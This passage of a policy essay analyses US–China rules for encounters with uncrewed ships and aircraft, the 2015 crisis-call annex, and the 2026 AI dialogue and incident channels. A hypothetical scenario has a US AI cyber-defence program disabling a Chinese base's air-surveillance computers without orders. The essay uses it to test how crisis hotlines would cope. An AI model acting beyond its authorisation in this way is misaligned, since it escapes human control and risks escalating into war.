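The second stage is a small negotiation with China through the existing Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) talks. The two sides would add a few words to the current agreements to cover uncrewed vessels and aircraft explicitly. Both would say they will follow the existing international rules as far as practicable until the UN agencies revise them. These changes could go in an annex, without a new agreement.

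The third stage is longer and would take a good deal more trust. Its main measures are:

1. Each side gives out working radio frequencies on which crewed ships and aircraft can reach its uncrewed ones, where feasible.
2. Neither side blinds the other's navigation and collision sensors or interferes with its control and communication systems.
3. Both operate uncrewed aircraft so as to minimize the danger to other aircraft.
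4. Neither puts nuclear weapons on uncrewed ships, aircraft or submarines.
5. Either side may exempt its uncrewed systems from all of this for as long as it needs to, except from the nuclear ban.

Shugart also proposes that each side tell the other when one of its craft has "gone rogue", meaning nobody has effective control of it anymore. He suggests areas where uncrewed craft would operate only unarmed. He does not expect the two militaries to agree on permanent areas, so one or both would announce them during a period of tension.

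The second measure would fill the largest gap in the memorandum. The rules on lights and lasers protect people, but nothing in the text protects the cameras and radio link that a drone boat has instead of sailors. Shugart expects both sides to attack each other's communications in a war, so this is also the measure a navy would drop first, and the fifth measure would make that lawful.

### Why go first

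Shugart thinks the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China refuses, or agrees and then ignores them. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* reported his three reasons. First, the Americans would give up very little, because they would probably program their craft to behave this way anyway. Second, a public declaration would set the terms of the debate and put some pressure on Beijing. Third, accidents become less likely when even one side behaves predictably.

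The last argument is the best of the three because it does not depend on China reacting. The second could backfire, and Shugart himself says that an American first move might make China more suspicious.

Shugart tested his options in a tabletop exercise, run with the Hoover Institution, about a crisis in the South China Sea around 2030. In the scenario, an American carrier group supports the Philippines, and both powers have large fleets of drones and uncrewed boats. The participants favored adopting the rules unilaterally. But the exercise also suggested that in a full crisis one or both sides would set the rules aside, because they would want to use uncrewed craft for pressure. Shugart calls shooting down a drone a "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation, a smaller step than shooting down a pilot. The exercise records what invited experts expect, and real commanders might act differently.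 Still, if the freedom to destroy drones keeps a crisis from getting worse, protecting them as fully as crewed ships could make escalation more likely. Shugart's exemption clause is meant to address this problem, but it would let the rules lapse when the danger is greatest.

### The broader proposals of 2021

Three years earlier, Michael Horowitz, Lauren Kahn and Paul Scharre had started from the technology rather than the existing texts, proposing confidence-building measures for military AI in general, including an incidents agreement for autonomous systems. Horowitz and Scharre's CNAS paper (2021) covers the limits of machine learning and the use of AI in nuclear operations as well as autonomous weapons. They base their argument on all countries' shared interest in avoiding unintended war, and suggest shared standards for giving notice about AI-enabled systems.

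Shugart's version is narrower. It covers the ships and aircraft of two countries and would amend texts that both have already signed. Scharre helped to shape it, and Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a workshop at which he and Shugart took the participants through a draft. The narrow version is easier to negotiate, since most of the changes could go in an annex. The broad one could cover things that encounter rules do not, such as software that recommends targets. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) raises the questions of what happens when an autonomous drone ship from one country collides with another's and when an AI system launches a cyberattack on the wrong target. A revised Encounter memorandum could help with the collision but not with the cyberattack.

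### Keeping nuclear weapons off uncrewed craft

The nuclear ban is the only item on Shugart's list that neither side could suspend. It would go further than the November 2024 statement, in which both presidents said that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, because it also covers where the weapons are. A 2026 version of the proposal adds a consultation body modeled on the MMCA.

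A ban like this is very hard to check. Shugart's own report lists the presence of a nuclear weapon among the things that outsiders could not readily verify. One expert he interviewed said the ban might conflict with the Pentagon's long-standing policy of not discussing whether a particular ship, submarine or aircraft carries nuclear weapons. A consultation body could ask about a suspicious deployment, and the other side would learn something from repeated evasive answers, but the body could not inspect the inside of a vessel. Each government would therefore have to take the other's word about whether craft such as the extra-large submarines China paraded in 2025 carried nuclear weapons.

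### Conduct is visible and autonomy is not

Shugart wants rules whose observance the other side can verify for itself, since distrustful governments will suspect violations where they cannot check. According to the report, ships, aircraft and sensors can observe a craft's position, movement, lights, markings and broadcasts, and whether it follows the rules in an ordinary encounter. Sometimes they can also detect whether it is armed. They cannot readily determine who owns it, how many others are in the area, or how it would respond to an attack.

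Observers also cannot tell whether software or a person is steering an uncrewed boat. A remotely piloted boat and an autonomous one can share the same hull, engine and antennas, because they differ almost entirely in their code, which the owner could change overnight with an update. Any rule that limited autonomy, for instance by requiring human control near foreign warships, would therefore depend on trust. Special lights for autonomous craft would not solve this, because observers could not check whether the lights correctly showed how a boat was being steered.

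Shugart would avoid the problem by regulating how a craft behaves, whether a person or a machine is steering it. This seems right for avoiding collisions, because a destroyer's captain needs to know whether the boat ahead will turn and can see whether it did.

The encounter rules work less well after an accident, because the same swerve could be a software fault, an operator's mistake or an order, and each calls for a very different response. Notice that a craft is out of control would help if it came before the collision. If it came afterwards, nobody could check it, and a government could use it to deny a deliberate ramming. The practical remedy is probably to hold the owner responsible in every case, as with a crewed ship whose helmsman makes a mistake, and to review the sensor records at the next MMCA meeting, though both navies would be reluctant to hand them over.

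### A drone boat meets a destroyer

If a Chinese destroyer approaches an American drone boat on routine patrol in the South China Sea, under the existing rules both vessels should identify themselves, answer calls, use agreed signals, keep a safe distance and behave properly.

Identification is the easiest requirement for the uncrewed boat to meet. Software can broadcast the boat's identity and position, show the right lights, and recognize the destroyer from its own transmissions or a camera image. If the Americans choose to broadcast, the Chinese watch officer will know whose boat it is, but not whether anyone is watching through its cameras.

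The destroyer's crew then radios to ask what the boat will do next. Software can reply with the boat's course and speed, and current language models could manage a longer exchange. But if the crew then demands that the boat leave the area, the reply would state a government's position on who may sail there, so a remote operator with proper authority should give it. The operator needs a working satellite link, which can fail and is easy to jam. If the boat goes silent, the Chinese crew cannot tell a refusal from a fault. No current rule forbids the destroyer from causing that silence by jamming the link.

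CUES reduces common messages to fixed phrases and codes, which suit a machine better than conversation does. The COLREGs prescribe lights for a ship that cannot maneuver as the rules require. A drone boat with a dead engine could use these lights, but they would mislead other ships if the boat had lost contact with its operators and was still steering itself correctly. Shugart's loss-of-control signal would therefore need a different form.

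Software may keep a safe distance better than a tired crew. If the destroyer is crossing from the boat's right, the boat must give way, and a program can work out the turn early and make it. If the destroyer comes from the left, the boat should hold its course and maneuver only if the destroyer fails to keep clear, and programmers have to decide when that has happened. The memorandum deliberately sets no minimum distance, but the program will contain some threshold, and a patient opponent can find it by approaching repeatedly. Shugart's report calls the product of such probing "stimulative intelligence". A captain who knows that the boat always turns away at a certain range could herd it off its route without breaking anything. The Americans could vary the threshold or let an operator take over, but either change would work against the purpose of the rules by making the boat less predictable.

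The COLREGs also require a lookout, which Breaking Defense lists among the precautions that an uncrewed vessel by definition cannot take. Cameras and microphones monitored by an attentive operator ashore might satisfy the purpose of the rule, but this has to be set out in writing, along with who counts as the ship's master.

Most of the rules on how crews should behave have no meaning for an uncrewed boat, which has nobody aboard to make a rude gesture or be dazzled by a laser. They still protect the crew of a destroyer that meets one, and the rule against simulating attacks matters more than before, because Ukraine has used uncrewed boats as weapons in its war with Russia. *PLA Insights from Ukraine's Asymmetric USV Operations* (Cheung and Au, 2025) reports that Chinese analysts study those operations closely. A captain who would think a crewed patrol boat rude or careless for heading straight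 at the destroyer may take a drone boat on the same course for a bomb, and has perhaps a minute to decide how to respond. An annex for uncrewed craft would do well to begin with a rule against steering directly at a crewed ship, because software can be programmed to follow it and compliance can be checked by radar.

Finally, the destroyer's crew might lower a boat and take the drone in tow. The memorandum's clause on boarding and salvage would forbid this if the drone met its definition of a military vessel.

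### Would anyone keep such rules?

Crewed forces have often broken the existing encounter rules, as the intercept record shows. Shugart's report adds that Soviet warships deliberately bumped American ships in the 1980s, more than a decade after Moscow signed the incidents agreement. It also notes that border agreements between India and China did not prevent deadly clashes from 2020 on, but it credits those agreements with the fact that troops fought with fists and clubs instead of guns. This evidence suggests that such rules are better at limiting the harm from confrontations than at preventing them.

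Uncrewed craft both weaken and strengthen the incentives for harassment. Shugart believes that China deliberately makes American operations feel risky to discourage them. A drone has no crew to frighten, so harassing one should discourage operations less, but it is also less risky, and a captured drone can be taken apart and studied. Software would also make some violations harder to explain away. A government can blame one dangerous pass on an inexperienced pilot, but if twenty drones of the same type all cut across ships' bows in the same way, somebody very likely programmed them to.

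### Chinese proposals and objections

Chinese institutes have produced ideas similar to Shugart's. Huang reported in *China and US 'need rules' for underwater drone clashes* that, after the glider affair, Yan Yan, a maritime lawyer at the National Institute for South China Sea Studies, said that CUES did not apply to underwater drones but that an added appendix could cover them. Valencia, who is attached to the same institute, called for voluntary US–China guidelines on drones in, over and below waters under foreign jurisdiction. That wording would bring in the old dispute over surveillance in the exclusive economic zone, which the Encounter memorandum left aside.

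The same dispute lies behind the main Chinese objection. *China-US Maritime Crisis Management*, from CISS, a center at Tsinghua University, says that China sees a code for military encounters as "giving seat belts to speeders" because it would let Washington manage the risks of operations that Beijing wants it to stop. Drones add to this objection because they can stay near China's coast longer than a crewed plane and put no American at risk. Hu Bo has warned that their growing use increases the danger of "friction and misjudgment". That danger could be a reason for rules, but Beijing may see it as a reason for fewer drones.

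Both countries also have reasons to leave the status of uncrewed craft unclear, since China can then treat the next glider as an unidentified object and the United States can send one where it would hesitate to send a ship. American requests to extend the rules to coast guards are a discouraging precedent. SCSPI says that China has not responded to them, and finds this unsurprising. Verification would be another obstacle because, according to Shugart's report, China tends to see trust as a condition for inspection rather than a result of it. The report also says that China prefers multilateral arrangements to bilateral ones, so Beijing might accept Yan's appendix to CUES more readily than an American draft for the MMCA.

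China accepts that the danger exists. In a 2021 position paper, quoted in Lonergan (2026), *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, it warned that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation". Its own uncrewed fleet may give it a stronger reason to extend the encounter rules. The reporter Albee Zhang, in *Can AI-assisted unmanned vessels be Beijing's answer to South China Sea patrols?*, describes a proposal by Chinese researchers for wave-powered drone boats that would patrol distant waters for months. The more such craft China deploys, the more it has to lose when another country's sailors seize one. The Soviet Union's own growing surveillance helped persuade it to sign the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, and China's could have the same effect.

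## Crisis calls and the new channels for AI incidents

After a collision or a shootdown, senior officials have to find out whether the other side acted deliberately and what it will do next. In 2008 the two defense ministries agreed on a secure line for such conversations, the Defense Telephone Link, which carries voice and video. The crisis-call annex of September 2015 sets out how they should use the link. The annex is part of the Notification memorandum, although it covers events that can't be announced in advance.

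### How a crisis call comes about

The annex describes a sequence that starts on paper:

1. The side that wants to talk sends a written proposal through the two offices that handle notifications. The proposal names the caller and the official requested, gives the reason for the call, and suggests a time and an alternative. It also specifies voice, video or a non-secure phone line.
2. In normal times the proposal should come 48 hours ahead. In a crisis, either side may request a call without notice.
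3. The other side should reply in writing within 24 hours, accepting or declining.
4. If the requested official is unavailable during a crisis, either side may propose someone else. If the two sides cannot agree on a time, either may pass the call down to a more junior official.
5. The call should take place, preferably within 48 hours of the proposal. If the secure line is down, the two sides should consider ordinary ones.

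A day is a long time to wait for an answer in an emergency. The delay probably suits the Chinese side in particular, because the Central Military Commission under Xi, rather than the defense minister, commands the armed forces, so the minister needs to know what he is allowed to say before he takes a call.

The annex is voluntary and does not define a crisis, so either side can comply by refusing a call in writing within 24 hours. The only consequence of a refusal is that the two sides should discuss it at the yearly review of notifications, as they should every proposed call. That review has met irregularly, if at all.

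### How the two sides have used the line

Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the first call over the link in April 2008. Neither ministry publishes a log, so outsiders know only of the calls and refusals that one side chose to announce.

A call in October 2020 was close to the kind the annex was written for, whichever line carried it. American intelligence suggested that Chinese commanders feared a US attack. General Mark Milley, then the most senior US military officer, called his counterpart Li Zuocheng on 30 October to say that none was coming, as Milley told Congress the following year. The danger came entirely from a false belief, which a call can correct if the listener has some trust in the caller.

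The best-known refusal came after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina on February 4, 2023. The balloon had drifted across the United States. Washington called it a surveillance craft, while Beijing said it was a civilian airship blown off course. The Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, arguing that open lines of communication matter most at such moments. China declined, and its Defense Ministry said on February 9 that the United States, by using force, had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

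China had suspended several military meetings six months earlier, but not the telephone link. The equipment and a written procedure were in place, but Beijing did not want to talk, and the annex did not require it to.

Senior officers began speaking again in December 2023, a month after the Biden–Xi summit, and Austin talked by video with China's new defense minister, Dong Jun, the following April. In November 2024 Dong refused to meet Austin at a conference in Laos, which China blamed on American arms sales to Taiwan. *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024) described the refusal as the first such breakdown in a year.

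### An AI incident, hour by hour

Suppose an AI program defending US military networks traces an intruder to a Chinese naval base and, without any order, disables the base's air-surveillance computers. This would look like preparation for an air raid. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University warns that rivals could easily misinterpret AI-enabled cyber incidents as intentional escalation.

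At hour 0 the base loses its view of the airspace. In the best case, the Americans notice immediately and propose a call between the two defense chiefs. They don't have to give advance notice, and the annex doesn't prevent the Chinese minister from taking the call within minutes.

Beijing should reply within 24 hours of the proposal, whether it accepts, offers a deputy, or refuses. The two officials should preferably speak within 48 hours of the proposal. If the Pentagon took six hours to discover what its program had done, these periods would end 30 and 54 hours after the incident.

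In that call, the American official could say that nobody had ordered the intrusion, that the program was now switched off, and that no American forces were preparing to attack. China could partly check the last statement using radar and satellites, but it would have to trust the official on the first two. The program's logs would be the obvious evidence for those, but they would also show how the program worked and which other networks it had entered, so the Pentagon would be very unlikely to hand them over within two days.

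The Americans might not understand the logs yet either. The cause could be a flaw in the model, a careless instruction, or tampering by an outsider, and finding out which can take weeks. Until then, nobody could promise that other copies of the program would work as intended. Beijing might not know whether its own automated defenses had struck back. If they had, the exchange would have been over before either official heard of it.

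The annex could therefore be valuable in helping the two sides hold their forces still while they investigated, but it would not help them determine by hour 48 whether the act was deliberate, who was responsible, or whether it would happen again.

### What the leaders have agreed about AI

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, which took place in Geneva the following May. They reached their first concrete understanding on the subject in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Lonergan). This statement covers only the final decision, not software that detects launches or ranks options for a president, and it provides no way to check compliance.

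The Geneva dialogue did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Trump and Xi agreed to start a new one during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

The texts that followed Xi's state visit in September 2026 are the most specific so far, but still very short. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both the American and the Chinese text. The American text says that the two countries "established" a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese text says that they agreed to establish an AI Dialogue, with the next exchange "in November 2026". Both also include an agreement to establish a bilateral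 communication channel for what the American text calls SI incidents and the Chinese text calls AI incidents.

"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The White House said the two presidents had agreed to use the term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese government evidently saw it differently, since Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and later Chinese statements kept to "AI". The difference may be harmless, but an English reader could think an "SI incident" involves only the most powerful systems, and officials on a hotline should not have to clarify the term during an emergency.

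Neither text defines an incident, sets a deadline for reporting one, or specifies who reports to whom. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a 10 November speech by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads on the matter for Washington. He spoke of a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents and of exchanging best practices for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The 2015 annex is more detailed, with named offices and a 24-hour reply.

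It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Neither the Chinese account of the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November nor Bessent's published remarks afterwards mentions a separate session. Bessent had said the meeting would advance the dialogue, so the two governments may count their talks there as the promised exchange.

### The Shenzhen understanding

On 20 November, after returning from Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had reached an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) gives the exact words, which contain three different rules.

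In the first version, "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Read literally, this requires human involvement even when a ship's automatic gun chooses which incoming missile to shoot first or a drone boat decides to turn left. In the second version, SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", which leaves minor actions to software. In the third, no major military operation should be "launched without a human being involved". A person approves the start, but software might be free to run the rest of the operation.

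The third version would be the easiest for both militaries to accept, because neither is likely to let a program start a war on its own. The first would require both to change weapons they already have. "Involved" is also vague, since it could mean that a person approves each target, watches a screen with the power to interrupt, or signed an order the week before.

In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication on AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The article presents this as Xi's view, not as something the presidents agreed, and does not mention military AI. In Shenzhen, Trump instead warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*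 (2026). More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately. Xi's general phrase about human control fits all three versions. But China has not publicly accepted any of them, so an American official who accused the PLA of breaking the understanding could cite only a television interview.

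### The promised crisis-communication memorandum

The September visit also produced an agreement between the two militaries to sign a memorandum "as soon as possible" on strengthening crisis communication and prevention, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) called the one-page Chinese statement "light on details". Neither government has published what the memorandum will say.

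The crisis communications working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) reports that the talks were led by Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the PLA's office for international cooperation. They discussed "additional channels" for managing crises and ways to communicate quickly. The Chinese Defense Ministry's account, in Global Times (2026), refers to carrying out the presidents' consensus and avoiding miscalculation. Neither account mentions AI or names the memorandum. The American account calls the meeting annual, but the Chinese account counts it as the fourth, which means the two militaries have skipped a few years if the count begins with the group they set up in 2020.

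Both sides wanted a deal before Shenzhen, but the talks moved slowly. On 15 November, *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (Tserkovny, 2026) relayed a South China Morning Post report that cited the newspaper's sources and blamed disagreements inside the US administration. Beijing, not Washington, is usually the reluctant side. By early December there was no public report of a signing.

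### Beside the 2014 memoranda, under other ministries

None of the AI agreements, as quoted in public, mentions the 2014 memoranda or the telephone link. Different people also run the AI agreements. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York on 20 September, during their consultations on economic and trade issues. In Geneva two years earlier, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the Foreign Ministry's North American department led the Chinese side.

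There is a sensible case for this arrangement, because many serious AI incidents would start with a company's model and a defense ministry may be the last to hear of them. But military incidents could involve both systems. In the example of the naval base, the Pentagon would propose a call under the annex, and the Treasury might send an alert through the AI incident channel. Two ministries in Beijing would then receive separate accounts, written by people with different information, and would probably look for contradictions between them.

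The planned memorandum is closer to the 2014 texts, because the same two ministries would sign it and it concerns the same kind of call. It could replace the 2015 annex, add to it, or exist alongside it. The two sides could have amended the annex by consent, and they have not said why they want a new document. One possible reason is that presidents like to announce new agreements.

### Confidence-building without verification

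In early November 2026, Lonergan argued that people should judge the September agreements as confidence-building measures, not arms control, because the agreements have no enforcement or verification and would not slow either country's AI development or change the balance of power between them.

In Lonergan's account, both governments expect large military advantages from AI in intelligence, targeting and command, and neither wants to fall behind. Both also worry about AI in systems that bear on nuclear use, even if humans keep the final decision. China also sees AI as a risk to the security of the regime and the Party, a concern Washington does not share. Lonergan thinks the Cold War record can help explain some of this, but that the nature of the technology brings new difficulties and new opportunities.

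Her classification seems right, and it also shows how the AI incident channel changed between the proposal and the final text. By her account, the Americans proposed in New York a mechanism for notifying each other of "AI-related national security incidents". The September texts say only "SI incidents" and "AI incidents". The broader wording covers a company's runaway model, but it no longer makes clear that a military failure counts.

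Researchers in both countries had been asking for something like this for years. The Brookings Institution in Washington and CISS have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. A January 2024 Brookings roadmap by Graham Webster and Ryan Hass urged the two governments to discuss military uses of AI and to focus on what they could realistically agree on. Xiao (2026), the deputy director of CISS, argues from the Chinese side in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. Xiao found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks while incidents multiplied.

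Tsinghua scholars have proposed narrow steps instead of a sweeping framework: technical exchanges on evaluating AI safety, joint or parallel exercises with imagined incidents, work on shared terms, and a channel for reporting real incidents. The exercises seem most useful for the military problem. Officials who had worked through the naval-base case together would at least know which questions the other side asks first and whether the two channels would produce conflicting answers.

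### When silence is useful

Better procedures do not help if one side wants the other to worry. After the balloon shootdown, refusing the US call did China little harm and signaled anger without moving any ships. If Washington fears escalation more than Beijing does, or shows its fear more openly, an unanswered call puts pressure on Washington. On this view, calls on a new AI channel would go unanswered in the very crises it was built for.

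The record supports much of this. Silence works as a protest when both sides already know roughly what happened, as they did with the balloon. But when a government cannot tell whether its air-surveillance computers failed because of a software error or an approaching attack, refusing to listen is dangerous for that government too. The 2020 call went through in a similar situation, when the Chinese side was the one that was afraid.

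The annex also helps when the other side does not want to talk. The written proposal for a call has to state the reason for it, so the Pentagon can use it to deliver its main message, that the program acted without orders and has been switched off. The Chinese ministry would receive that message even if it then declined the call. A junior substitute could take the details, so the Americans would not see a minister come to the phone.

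Keeping the AI incident channel under civilian ministries might protect it only partly when military ties break down. Beijing tends to cut military ties first, but in August 2022 it suspended climate talks with Washington along with the military ones. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that China treated the earlier AI dialogue much like the climate talks, as one pillar of the wider relationship.
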